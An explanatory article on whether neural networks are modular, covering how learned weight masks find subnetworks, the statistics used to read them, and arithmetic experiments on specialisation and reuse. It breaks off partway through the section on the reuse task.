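# Are neural networks modular? What weight masks show about subnetworks and out-of-distribution generalisation

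## What modularity means and why it might matter for generalisation

A system is modular when it consists of separable parts that each perform a function. A car's brakes and cooling system are separable, for example, because a mechanic can repair one without touching the other. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind most current machine learning, are not necessarily modular, because nobody ordinarily assigns functions to their parts. Training adjusts all the parts together to reduce errors on a set of examples, and any division of labour is a by-product. Researchers want to know whether such a division arises, partly because it would make networks easier to understand, and partly because it might explain how they behave on data unlike their training data. Performing well on such data is called out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation.

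A neural network consists of simple units, called neurons, arranged in successive layers. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by another number, called a weight. It then adds up the products, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the result on. Training changes the weights in many small steps. Setting some of a network's weights to zero leaves a subnetwork.

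A single neuron is enough to show how a weight mask works. Suppose it has two inputs, *a* and *b*, with weights 2 and 3 and no nonlinear function, so it outputs 2*a* + 3*b*. When *a* = 4 and *b* = 5, the output is 23. Setting the second weight to zero leaves 2*a*, or 8. A weight mask records which weights are kept as a list of ones and zeros, one per weight, so the mask in this case is (1, 0). The inverted mask, (0, 1), keeps what the original removed and gives 3*b*, or 15. Both subnetworks have functions that are easy to name, doubling and tripling. A network with a million weights has 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible masks, and it is far from obvious that any of them leaves a subnetwork whose function is as easy to name. Researchers therefore use a learning procedure to search for the mask while the weights stay frozen.

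### Structural and functional modules

"Module" has two meanings in this literature. A structural module is a group of neurons with strong connections to each other and weak connections to the rest, whatever they compute. A functional module is a subnetwork that suffices to perform a stated function, such as adding two numbers or recognising a digit. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) proposed the functional definition at the level of individual weights, because earlier methods that clustered neurons could not connect the clusters to anything the network did. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022), however, classifies this approach as structural because it defines modules through weights.

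Either kind of modularity can occur without the other. Csordás and colleagues point out that neurons can act as mere "wires". For example, inputs *a* and *b* might both feed one hidden neuron, which feeds two outputs. One function carries *a* to the first output and another carries *b* to the second. These functions share no weights, but both pass through the same neuron. Both work as long as only one input is active at a time and only the matching output is read. A method can therefore separate them by grouping weights, but not by grouping neurons.

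For the opposite failure there is a direct experiment. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, joined two densely connected groups of 25 neurons and varied the fraction *p* of possible connections between them. Each group received its own image of a handwritten digit. To solve the task, a group had to recognise its own digit and needed only one bit about the other: whether it was odd or even. That is about as clear an invitation to divide the work as one could design. A standard measure of structural modularity, *Q*, compares the wiring with a random one, and in this design

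$$Q = \frac{1-p}{2(1+p)},$$

which runs from 0 with every connection present to 0.5 with none. Even at *Q* above 0.4, where fewer than about one in nine of the possible connections between the groups exist, each group showed only weak specialisation for its own digit. The measures rose sharply only close to the maximum. This is a toy setting, but one counterexample is enough to block the general inference from structure to function. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026), a paper on image classifiers, has a similar complaint: enforcing clusters in the weights lowers accuracy and fails to give the clusters meaningful roles.

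Looking at single neurons can also hide modularity for a reason unrelated to wiring. Neuroscientists test for separate machinery by double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs function A and spares B, and damage to another part does the reverse. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, applied this test to recurrent networks, which process their input step by step, trained on 11 cognitive tasks. In one type of network, they compared two tasks with no computation in common. Silencing the neurons most associated with either task impaired the other so much that the index of double dissociation was 0.00. When they rotated the coordinate system and silenced directions in the joint activity of all the neurons instead, the index rose to 0.37, and a more flexible linear transformation raised it to 0.47. So a computation can be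 modular even if no single neuron is specialised. However, the separation was partial, and it was between patterns of activity rather than subsets of weights.

### Specialisation and reuse

Csordás and colleagues look for two properties in a network with functional modules. Specialisation ($P_{\text{specialize}}$) means using different weights for different functions. Reuse ($P_{\text{reuse}}$) means using the same weights each time the same function is needed. Both are matters of degree. Without specialisation, the network has no separable parts. Specialisation also has a practical benefit, because if addition and multiplication use disjoint weights, further training on one cannot overwrite the other.

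Their arithmetic example shows the case for reuse most clearly. Suppose a network must compute *a* × *b* and also (*c* + *d*) × *e*, where *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are all whole numbers from 0 to 9. A programmer would write one multiplication routine and call it in both places. If the network does the equivalent, every example of either expression trains the same multiplier, so that multiplier gets more training from the same data. It also receives a wider range of inputs. Because *c* + *d* can be as large as 18, the shared multiplier is trained on first operands up to 18, and the network might compute 15 × 7 correctly as an instance of *a* × *b* even though *a* never exceeded 9 in training. A network with two separate multipliers has to learn multiplication twice, and the one it uses for *a* × *b* is never trained on anything above 9.

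To reuse the multiplier on the adder's output, a network has to deliver that output in the same format as a raw input. Csordás and colleagues suspect that ordinary networks have trouble learning this kind of routing. They also distinguish reuse from composition, since a network can share weights between two situations without combining its parts in an orderly way.

In *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024) derived how much training data modularity could save on tasks that are themselves modular. In their theoretical analysis, the number of examples a non-modular network needs grows exponentially with the dimensionality of the task, while the number a modular network needs does not depend on dimensionality. As a rough illustration, four independent subtasks with ten possible inputs each make 10,000 combinations, but a network that can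 learn each subtask separately has only forty cases to learn.

That argument assumes a network whose parts already match those of the task, but ordinary training tends not to produce one. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) trained small networks to compute four unrelated functions of four separate inputs. A modular solution would compute each function separately, but vastly more solutions mix the inputs in the early layers and unmix them later. Training produced one of these mixed solutions unless they added noise that grew with each neuron's activity. Noise of constant size made no difference.

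A penalty that pushes weights towards zero can have a related effect. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, trained one network on five arithmetic rules at once, including *a* + *b*, *ab* and the composite *a*(*a* + *b*), and then extracted the weights that mattered most for each rule. Without the penalty, the extracted subnetworks were large and did not fully preserve their rules. With a strong enough penalty, they were much smaller and nearly as accurate as the full network. The researchers could also reconnect extracted pieces, without retraining, to rebuild a composite computation that the network had learned. Whether a neural network is modular can therefore depend on how it was trained.

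### Two ways of meeting unfamiliar data

Test data can depart from training data in many ways, and two of them recur in research on subnetworks.

Systematic generalisation means handling new combinations of known parts that follow known rules. A person who learns the invented verb "to dax" can immediately understand "dax twice". *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands, to test whether recurrent networks could do the same. The network translates a command such as "jump twice" into a sequence of actions. After training on a random 80% of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. When training included only commands that require up to 22 actions and testing used commands that require more, the best result was 20.8%, although every element of the test commands had occurred in training. Newer models still have this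 difficulty. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports accuracy drops of 27–95% on unseen combinations of visual concepts. Training on more diverse combinations helped, but more data of the same kind was not enough to close the gap.

If a network has learned one set of weights for "jump twice" and another for "walk twice", it has no general representation of "twice" to reuse with a new verb.

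The other kind of unfamiliar data breaks a correlation that held in training. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) describes a network trained to tell cows from camels. Most cows in the training photographs are in green pastures and most camels are in deserts, so the network learns to classify the landscape and then fails on cows at the beach. The background is a spurious feature, which is correlated with the label in training but does not determine it. The animal's shape is an invariant feature, which determines the label in every environment. A training photograph of a cow on sand would be a bias-conflicting example, one in which the spurious feature points to the wrong label.

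The cows and camels example is a thought experiment, though later papers sometimes cite it as a result. The measurements behind it, which don't include camels, come from Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018). *Recognition in Terra Incognita* shows that a commercial system recognised cows in a pasture but missed or mislabelled cows on a beach. The paper's main experiment used photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the American Southwest. A classifier made errors on 19.06% of images from camera sites it had trained on and on 41.04% of images from new sites in the same region with the same species.

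Why does ordinary training fall for this? Arjovsky and colleagues give a small model:

$$X_1 \sim N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y = X_1 + N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 = Y + N(0,1).$$

*Y* is the quantity to predict, $X_1$ is its cause and $X_2$ is one of its effects. Predicting *Y* from $X_1$ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in every environment, whatever the value of $\sigma^2$. Using both inputs gives coefficients of $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ on the cause and $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ on the effect, or about 0.09 and 0.91 when $\sigma^2 = 10$. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which is ordinary training that minimises average loss on the training data, selects the second predictor because it is more accurate on that data. Its predictions become badly wrong as soon as something other than *Y* changes $X_2$.

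Specialisation would be the useful property for generalisation. If a network used different weights for shape and background, one could delete the background weights and keep a classifier that relies on shape. Some researchers claim to have found such subnetworks in biased image classifiers.

### Pruning and the lottery ticket hypothesis

Researchers were pruning networks before they became interested in functional modules. Pruning removes weights from a trained network to make it smaller and reduce the compute it needs, and it can often remove more than 90% of them without loss of accuracy. But pruned networks were thought to be hard to train from scratch. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found a way to do it. They trained a randomly initialised network, removed the weights with the smallest magnitudes, reset the remaining weights to their initial values, and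 trained the resulting subnetwork, usually repeating the cycle several times. For several small networks on image tasks, subnetworks of 10–20% of the original size or less matched the full network's accuracy in no more training time.

The starting values were crucial. In a small network for handwritten digits, the subnetwork with 21% of the weights reached its lowest validation loss 38% earlier than the full network. With new random starting values, the same connections took about two and a half times as long as with their original ones. Such subnetworks are called "winning tickets" because they drew lucky initial weights. The lottery ticket hypothesis holds that a randomly initialised dense network contains a subnetwork that, trained alone, can match the full network's accuracy in at most the same number of training steps.

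A winning ticket performs the entire task of its parent network, so finding one doesn't show whether the network divides the task among different parts. Its accuracy is measured on data similar to the training data. According to a later variant, the functional lottery ticket hypothesis, some subnetwork trained alone would do better than the full network on unfamiliar data.

### Existence, detection and explanation

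*Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (2026) calls the evidence on functional modularity mixed. One difficulty is that three questions are easily confused: whether trained networks contain functional modules, whether a weight mask can find them, and whether they explain how a network behaves out of distribution.

A network could have modules that no mask isolates. The separable directions that Saha and colleagues found are spread across all the neurons, but a mask can only keep or drop individual weights. A mask could also produce a working subnetwork where there was no module before, since masks can find subnetworks that perform well even in networks with random, untrained weights. Béna and Goodman (2021) acknowledged this in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, where they used masks to measure specialisation.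 Before relying on the masks, they checked that they did substantially better on trained networks.

Even if a mask reveals a shape module in a classifier, the full classifier may still call the cow on the beach a camel, because the weights that respond to sand affect the output more than the ones that respond to shape. An engineer might be able to reuse the module, but explaining the error would require understanding how the whole network combines its parts.

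## How a weight mask is trained and read

The obvious way to search for a useful mask is gradient descent, the procedure that also trains the weights. Gradient descent changes numbers a little at a time in whatever direction reduces the error, but a mask entry can only be 0 or 1. Most of the mathematics in Csordás and colleagues' method deals with this mismatch.

### The training procedure

The method starts with a network that has already learned its full task. In their conference slides, Csordás and colleagues use a network that adds and multiplies numbers and outputs only the last two digits of the result, so 75 + 85 gives 60 and 43 × 25 gives 75. They freeze the trained network's weights and choose a target task, the function whose module they want to find. To find the addition module, they train a mask on the addition problems alone. They train a separate mask on the multiplication problems,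 using the same frozen weights.

In these experiments, the target task is always a subset of the original training examples, so the network can already perform it before masking. The mask only has to identify the weights involved.

Each weight $w_i$ receives a number of its own, the logit $l_i$, which determines how likely the mask is to keep that weight. The higher the logit, the higher the probability. All logits start at about 2.197, which corresponds to a keep probability of 0.9, so the first masks remove roughly a tenth of the weights. Training then repeats four steps:

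1. Draw a random mask, with an entry $m_i$ of 0 or 1 for each weight, according to the current probabilities.
2. Multiply each weight by its entry, $w_i' = w_i m_i$.
3. Run examples of the target task through the masked network and compute the loss, which measures its errors, plus a penalty for keeping weights.
4. Use backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, to find how the total depends on each logit, and move each logit slightly in the direction that reduces it. The weights stay as they are.

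Csordás and colleagues trained each arithmetic mask for 20,000 steps. A single random mask is a noisy test of any particular weight, so they split each batch of examples into four parts (eight in some experiments) and used a different mask for each part. After training, they used a fixed mask $M$ instead of random ones, with a 1 for every weight whose keep probability is above 0.5 and a 0 for every other weight.

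Mask entries are limited to 0 and 1 so that a mask can remove weights but not rescale them. Allowing any value would be simpler, since gradient descent could then adjust the entries directly, but rescaling can change what the network computes. Suppose a neuron outputs 2*a* + 3*b*. Mask entries of 1/2 and 1/3 would turn this into *a* + *b*, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the neuron contains a plain adder. With entries of 0 and 1, the only possible outputs are 0, 2*a*, 3*b* and 2*a* + 3*b*.

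### Sampling a mask that gradient descent can improve

One could draw a binary mask by tossing a biased coin for each weight. The trouble is that a coin toss has no gradient. Once the coin has landed, nothing in the result indicates how a slightly different bias would have changed it. Csordás and colleagues instead use a formula called the Gumbel-sigmoid, which keeps the randomness separate from the logit:

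$$s_i = \sigma\left(\frac{l_i - \log\left(\log U_1/\log U_2\right)}{\tau}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

$U_1$ and $U_2$ are random numbers between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each weight. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\tau$ is a positive constant called the temperature. For fixed $U_1$ and $U_2$, the score $s_i$ rises smoothly with the logit. Rounding $s_i$ gives the binary mask entry, so the mask keeps the weight if $s_i$ is above 0.5.

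For example, a weight starts with a logit of 2.197, and the temperature is 1. If $U_1 = 0.3$ and $U_2 = 0.6$, their logarithms are −1.204 and −0.511. The ratio of these is 2.357, and its logarithm is 0.857. Subtracting 0.857 from the logit leaves 1.340, and the sigmoid of 1.340 gives a score of about 0.79, so the mask keeps the weight. If $U_1 = 0.01$ and $U_2 = 0.9$, the same calculation gives a score of about 0.17, so the mask drops the weight.

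How often does each outcome occur? The score is above 0.5 exactly when the expression inside the sigmoid is positive, and that condition simplifies to

$$U_1 > U_2^{\,e^{l_i}}.$$

For a logit of 2.197, $e^{l_i}$ is 9. In the first draw, 0.6 to the ninth power is about 0.01, which is less than 0.3. In the second, 0.9 to the ninth power is about 0.39, which is more than 0.01. For a fixed value *u* of $U_2$, the probability that $U_1$ is large enough is $1-u^9$. Averaging this over all values of *u* gives 1 − 1/10, or 0.9. The same steps work for any logit:

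$$P(m_i = 1) = \int_0^1 \left(1-u^{\,e^{l_i}}\right)du = 1-\frac{1}{e^{l_i}+1} = \sigma(l_i).$$

So the keep probability is the sigmoid of the logit. It doesn't depend on the temperature, because dividing a number by a positive constant doesn't change its sign. The temperature does affect the gradients, but Csordás and colleagues argue that their optimiser, Adam, compensates by normalising them, and they set the temperature to 1 throughout.

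Rounding creates a new problem. A small change in $s_i$ from 0.79 to 0.80 leaves the rounded value at 1, so the gradient through the rounding step is zero and the logit would never move. The straight-through estimator gets around this by using the rounded value when the network computes its output and the unrounded one when backpropagation computes the gradient:

$$m_i = \left[\mathbb{1}_{s_i>0.5}-s_i\right]_{\text{stop}}+s_i.$$

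The symbol $\mathbb{1}_{s_i>0.5}$ is 1 if the score is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and "stop" means that backpropagation treats the bracket as a constant. With a score of 0.79, the bracket equals 0.21 and the sum is exactly 1. The gradient comes only from the last term, whose derivative with respect to the logit is $s_i(1-s_i)/\tau$, or about 0.164 here.

The neuron 2*a* + 3*b* shows how the error then changes the right logit. Suppose the target task is to output 2*a*, the loss is the squared error, the current mask keeps both weights, and both scores are 0.79. For *a* = 4 and *b* = 5, the output is 23 when it should be 8. The gradient for the logit of the weight on *b* is 2 × 15 × (3 × 5) × 0.164, or about 74. This is positive, so gradient descent lowers the logit. For *a* = 4 and *b* = −5, the output is −7, and the gradient for that logit is again about 74. The gradients for the logit of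 the weight on *a* are equal and opposite in the two examples, so they cancel. On average, training therefore removes the weight on *b* without pushing the mask to remove the weight on *a*.

The gradient is only an approximation, because it ignores a rounding step. In a deep network, these errors could build up if the signal passed through several rounding steps. Csordás and colleagues point out that this can't happen here, because the masks act directly on the weights and each gradient path contains at most one estimator.

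### The penalty and how to set it

The loss on the target task gives no reason to remove a weight that makes no difference to it. To remove such weights as well, Csordás and colleagues add a penalty to the loss:

$$r = \alpha\sum_i l_i.$$

The derivative of this sum with respect to each logit is $\alpha$, so the penalty pushes every logit down equally. A logit can stay high only if training on the target task pushes it up at least as hard. The constant $\alpha$ therefore sets how useful a weight must be to stay in the mask, and a poor choice can lead to the wrong conclusion about modularity.

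Suppose a network uses separate weights for addition and multiplication. If the penalty is too weak, the addition mask can retain many multiplication weights that do not disturb addition. The masked network may then still multiply, and the two masks will overlap heavily, which hides the modules. If the two operations instead share some weights that both need, too strong a penalty may remove those weights from both masks, and the remaining weights will look like two separate modules. A drop in accuracy on the target task is a sign that the penalty is too strong.

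To choose the penalty strength $\alpha$, Csordás and colleagues first train a mask on the full task. This mask should barely reduce accuracy, so any large drop must come from the masking itself. They increase $\alpha$ until accuracy starts to fall, then reduce it slightly until the masked network performs adequately, for example at more than 95% of the original accuracy. They then use the same setting for the subtasks. In their tests on arithmetic networks, the exact value mattered little, and a value chosen for layers of 800 units also worked for layers of 2,000. But the value varied widely between tasks. Multiplied by the batch size, $\alpha$ was 0.000001 for a network that solved linear equations and 0.001 for one trained on the SCAN commands. The learning rate and the number of training steps also needed tuning.

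The proportion of shared weights also depends on the size of the network. Networks that are too small for their task tend to share more weights, and in the arithmetic experiments the proportion kept changing as the networks grew well beyond the size the task required. An overlap of, say, 30% therefore describes one network and can't be read as a fact about addition and multiplication.

Converting keep probabilities into a final mask can also remove weights the network needs. Csordás and colleagues found that most keep probabilities ended up close to 0 or 1, and the cut-off at 0.5 changes little when that happens. But suppose a task needs only one of ten interchangeable weights, and each has a keep probability of 0.3. A random mask will contain at least one of them 97% of the time, so the network performs well throughout training, but the final mask removes all ten because 0.3 is below the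 cut-off. Something similar happened in the group's early experiments on SCAN. The network represented each word with a long list of numbers, which created many redundant connections into the next layer, and the cut-off removed all of that layer's input weights. They solved the problem by shortening the lists to 16 numbers.

### Reading a finished mask

The most direct way to read a mask trained on task A is to measure the masked network's accuracy on A and on another task, B. If the network does well on A and badly on B, the mask has removed something required for B. This is evidence of some specialisation, but the full network might still use every weight for B that it uses for A, plus a few more.

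Inverting the mask for A provides a stricter test, because B should survive only if it can do without A's weights. These are the accuracies one would expect:

| Test | A and B use separate weights | A and B share essential weights |
|---|---|---|
| Mask for A, tested on A | High | High |
| Mask for A, tested on B | Low | Low, unless A's weights include all that B needs |
| Inverted mask for A, tested on A | Low | Low |
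| Inverted mask for A, tested on B | High | Low |

When the inverted mask for B also spares A and impairs B, the result is a double dissociation.

Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that the inverted mask is informative only when the two sets of weights are entirely disjoint. Two functions that read the same inputs may share weights in the first layer and none afterwards. Inverting the mask for one would then remove first-layer weights that the other needs, and the second function would fail even if its main computation were completely separate. In a variant of the test, they therefore invert the mask only in the hidden layers and leave the input and output connections for both tasks in place. An inverted mask may also perform well on A itself, which would mean the network has a second set of weights that can do A.

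Overlap measures compare the masks themselves. If *A* and *B* now stand for the sets of weights that the two masks keep, intersection over union (IoU) is the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Intersection over minimum (IoMin) divides by the size of the smaller set instead:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}, \qquad \text{IoMin} = \frac{|A\cap B|}{\min(|A|,|B|)}.$$

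Suppose an addition mask keeps 100 weights, a multiplication mask keeps 380, and 90 weights are in both. The IoMin is 90/100, or 0.90, so multiplication uses nearly all of the addition weights. The two masks together contain 390 different weights, so the IoU is 90/390, or 0.23, which on its own would suggest that the masks are largely separate. Even if multiplication used every addition weight, the IoU would be only 100/380, or 0.26, because the masks differ so much in size. This size difference is realistic, since multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition in Csordás and colleagues' experiments.

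Neither measure has a natural threshold for "modular". Two random masks of 100 and 380 weights would share 38 on average in a network of 1,000 weights, but fewer than one in a network of 100,000. Even with a correction for chance, nobody knows how many weights two related functions should share. Csordás and colleagues therefore rely on changes in accuracy wherever they can, and draw conclusions from overlap alone only when it differs greatly from a reference value.

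### Earlier and current uses of learned masks

Learned masks were originally a way to make one network do several jobs. In *Piggyback*, Mallya, Davis and Lazebnik (2018) started from an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. They froze it and learned one mask and one new output layer for each of five further tasks, such as identifying birds or sketches. Each weight had an adjustable score that started at 0.01, and the mask kept the weight as long as the score was at least 0.005, with no sampling. On four of the five tasks, the masked network made slightly fewer errors than a separate network retrained for that task (11.87% against 12.49% when identifying car models). A mask needs only one bit per weight, so each added task took up about 3% of the space of a full copy of the network.

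*Piggyback* also shows a risk in using masks to look for modules: a mask can adapt a network to a new task rather than locate a function it already performs. With only a new output layer, a network trained on photographs got 58.53% of the sketches wrong, and adding a mask over its frozen weights reduced the error to 22.70%. Choosing target tasks from the original training data, as Csordás and colleagues do, reduces this risk, though masks can achieve some performance even on random weights. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning* (2025) also learns masks over frozen weights, using them to adapt models that process both images and text.

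*NeuroSurgeon* (Lepori, Pavlick and Serre, 2023) is a Python library for analysing widely used models by learning masks over their weights or neurons. It offers one method that samples masks at random and another, continuous sparsification, that starts with fractional mask values and gradually moves them to zero or one.

A more recent tool, DiscoGP, applies the sampling formula and straight-through estimator described above to language models. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, designed it to mask weights and also edges, the connections through which a model's larger components pass information to each other. It has a different penalty, based on the keep probabilities themselves instead of the logits, so it measures the expected size of the subnetwork. The bigger change is an additional loss that applies to the inverted mask:

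$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{complete}} = -\sum_x\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{K}\log p_{1-m}(y_k\mid x).$$

Here $p_{1-m}(y_k\mid x)$ is the probability that the network with the inverted mask assigns to answer $y_k$ for input *x*. The loss is smallest when all *K* possible answers are equally likely, so that the rest of the network does no better than chance. This makes the search less likely to miss relevant parts, but it also weakens the inverted mask as evidence, because the mask was trained to produce a low score on the target task when inverted. In Csordás and colleagues' version, the inverted mask is not used in training, so its score is not a training target.

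Researchers disagree about whether removed parts should be set to zero. Many who study language models prefer to replace a component's output with its average or with its output for a different input. They argue that zeros can put a network into a state it never enters in normal use, so a failure may result from that unusual state rather than from the loss of a function. Yu and colleagues reply that replacement values still carry information about the input. When they ran subnetworks found with replacement values alone, with everything else set to zero, performance often fell to nearly random. Zeros seem the fairer test of whether a subnetwork suffices for a function, since nothing else in the network can help. The objection to zeros is stronger for inverted masks, where the informative result is often a failure.

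In *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*, Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) extended DiscoGP to HuBERT and Wav2Vec 2.0, two models that convert recorded speech into representations for other programs to use. One task was to identify which of 15 vowels a syllable contained. A classifier on top of the full, frozen Wav2Vec 2.0 reached 55.3% accuracy. With a mask that kept 3.1% of the weights and 0.6% of the edges, accuracy rose to 85.6%. This 30-point improvement suggests that the mask did more than locate a function the model already had, and Wei and colleagues suggest that mask training works partly like fine-tuning. The same procedure reached 74.3% on a model with random weights, so pretraining explains only part of the result.

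### Can masks detect sharing, and do repeated runs agree?

Csordás and colleagues often found less weight sharing than they expected, possibly because their method could not detect it. To check, they built sharing into a network that had learned to compute *a* + *b* and *c* + *d* through separate inputs and outputs. They copied the input and output weights of one sum over those of the other, so that the hidden layers could not treat the two sums differently. The masks for the two sums then overlapped almost completely in the hidden layers. They did not overlap in the first and last layers, which is correct because the copied weights had the same values as the originals but were still separate weights. This is good evidence that the method would have detected complete sharing elsewhere, but the check did not cover partial sharing.

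A mask might also depend on chance, because the samples are random and so are the selection and order of the training examples. Csordás and colleagues trained ten small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and selected ten random pairs of classes for each classifier. For every pair, they trained two masks independently on the same frozen network. The average IoU between the two masks was 93.26%, with a standard deviation of 0.96 points.

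A figure like this would mean little if the masks kept nearly all the weights, since two random masks that each keep 97% of them have an IoU of about 94%. Csordás and colleagues chose pairs of classes to make the masks as sparse as possible, and in most of their networks the masks removed far more weights than they kept. Redundancy is the more serious limitation. The researchers note that when several sets of weights can do the same job, different runs will find different ones. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, encourages such duplicates, but the networks in this check did not use it.

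Large language models may have far more redundancy. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) used DiscoGP to look for subnetworks of edges in GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Their main test was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is the name that occurs only once. They found two subnetworks, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both solved the task perfectly and had an IoU of only 4.1%. One of these searches included a penalty for reusing edges from the other, so the low overlap is expected, but it is surprising that accuracy did not fall. Chen and colleagues call the overlap close to chance, but the subnetworks shared 96 edges, and by simple arithmetic two random selections of those sizes would share about 46.

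Twenty runs without the extra penalty, which differed only in their random starting points, also produced different subnetworks. The subnetworks averaged 987 edges and 99.95% accuracy. Of the 6,560 edges that appeared in at least one subnetwork, only 20 (0.30%) appeared in all twenty. Across nine tasks and subtasks, the highest share was 1.03%. These percentages are not directly comparable with the 93.26% for CIFAR-10, since adding a run can only shrink the set of edges common to all runs.

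The few common edges are not an accident either. Chen and colleagues took the edges shared by a series of runs and tested them alone. Eleven edges were enough for over 90% accuracy, and three of those were enough for 86.7%. When they removed these three from existing subnetworks, average accuracy fell to 52.3%, close to guessing between the two names. When they prohibited the three during the search itself, it found no subnetwork with more than 80% accuracy on the whole task. However, the search still succeeded without the three edges when they split the task by the order of the names and looked for a subnetwork for each half. So whether a set of edges looks indispensable depends on how broadly one defines the function.

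The results also depend on what the mask has to reproduce. Chen and colleagues repeated the name task with another tool, Edge Pruning, under two losses. When the subnetwork had to match GPT-2's probabilities for every word in its vocabulary, the lowest IoU between any two runs was 0.34. When it only had to get the name right, the lowest IoU fell to 0.064, while average accuracy was slightly higher. Many subnetworks can satisfy an undemanding task, and a single run doesn't show how many.

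## Mask experiments on networks with known subtasks

Arithmetic tasks let the experimenter choose which functions a network must learn, which makes it easier to tell whether a mask has found a real one. Nobody knows in advance which functions a network trained on photographs ought to contain. Csordás and colleagues designed one arithmetic task to test specialisation and another to test reuse, and they made both demanding through the choice of inputs and outputs. In the specialisation task, two different operations use the same input and output units, which favours sharing weights. In the reuse task, two instances of the same operation have separate inputs and outputs, which favours separate weights. If function alone determined which weights a network uses, the masks for different operations would overlap little, and the masks for two instances of one operation would overlap almost completely.

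### Addition and multiplication

The network receives two numbers from 0 to 99 and has to add or multiply them, keeping only the last two digits of the result. Ten input units encode each digit, with exactly one switched on, and two more indicate the operation, for a total of 42 inputs. Twenty output units encode the answer.

Csordás and colleagues trained a feedforward network, in which data pass through the layers once, and an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network. The feedforward network had five layers of 2,000 units, although a smaller one with hidden layers of 400, 400 and 200 units could also solve the task. In both the feedforward network and the LSTM, the masks for addition and multiplication overlapped more in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers. They interpret this as some tendency to specialise, and suggest that the input and output layers may share weights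 because these layers help to select the operation.

With the addition mask, the feedforward network got every addition right and every multiplication wrong. With the multiplication mask, it scored 100% on multiplication and 1% on addition. The low scores may not mean that the network separates the two operations, because the way the masks are trained also makes such scores likely. While a mask trains on addition problems, the input unit for "multiply" is always off. Its weights have no effect on the error, so the penalty removes them, and the masked network no longer receives any signal that a problem is a multiplication. The feedforward network's mistakes fit this explanation. It tended to perform the operation its mask had trained on instead of the one requested, so it would answer 43 × 25 with 68. The LSTM tended to give answers that were neither the sum nor the product, which suggested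 to Csordás and colleagues that its two operations were more intertwined.

Inverted masks provide the stricter test. These are the average accuracies over ten runs (guessing would give 1%):

| Network | Weights removed | Addition | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | None | 100% | 100% |
| Feedforward | Those for addition | 13% | 69% |
| Feedforward | Those for multiplication | 20% | 17% |
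| LSTM | None | 100% | 100% |
| LSTM | Those for addition | 2% | 6% |
| LSTM | Those for multiplication | 1% | 2% |

Only the second row looks like specialisation. Without its addition weights, the feedforward network fails at addition but still gets most multiplications right. Removing its multiplication weights ruins both operations, so there is no double dissociation. In the LSTM, any removal ruins both operations.

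The lopsided result for the feedforward network is probably related to size, since multiplication uses 3.8 times as many weights as addition. Suppose addition uses 100 weights, multiplication uses 380, and they share 50. Removing the addition weights would remove only 13% of the multiplication weights, but removing the multiplication weights would remove half of the addition weights. A network with considerable sharing could therefore produce this pattern. But the inverted masks also remove shared weights from the first and last layers, so the hidden layers might be more separate than the table suggests. Inverting the masks only in the hidden layers would help to test this, but Csordás and colleagues report that variant only for their other arithmetic task.

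The LSTM's failure also has more than one possible interpretation, because a weight mask could miss the kind of separation that Saha and colleagues found in the joint activity of many neurons. Still, the evidence that addition and multiplication use different weights is weak in the feedforward network and absent in the LSTM. Csordás and colleagues call the separation limited and doubt that it would keep further training on one operation from disrupting the other.

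A later experiment gives some support to that doubt. Dietz and Klakow (2024), in *Block-Operations*, trained feedforward networks to add or multiply single digits, keeping only the last digit of the result. At first the networks saw all the addition problems but only those multiplication problems that combined a digit from 0 to 4 with one from 5 to 9. The researchers then swapped the restriction, so the networks saw all the multiplication problems but only some of the addition problems. After 2,000 more steps, even networks that had reached perfect accuracy before the swap got only 35% of the addition problems they no longer saw right. Training on multiplication may have overwritten addition, but training on a narrower range of addition problems could have caused some of the loss in accuracy on its own.

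### The same sum twice

In the reuse task, the network receives four numbers and outputs *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, again keeping only the last two digits of each sum. Each sum has its own input and output units, for a total of 80 inputs and 40 outputs. Both sums use the same operation and draw their operands from the same distribution, so the arithmetic doesn't require the network to learn addition twice.

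A feedforward network cannot send two pairs of numbers through the same adder at once. Csordás and colleagues therefore gave it one pair at a time, set the inputs for the other pair to zero, and ignored the unused output. An LSTM could add one pair after the other, because it applies the same weights at every step. They tested it with both pairs present for all six steps, and also with *a* and *b* for three steps followed by *c* and *d* for three.

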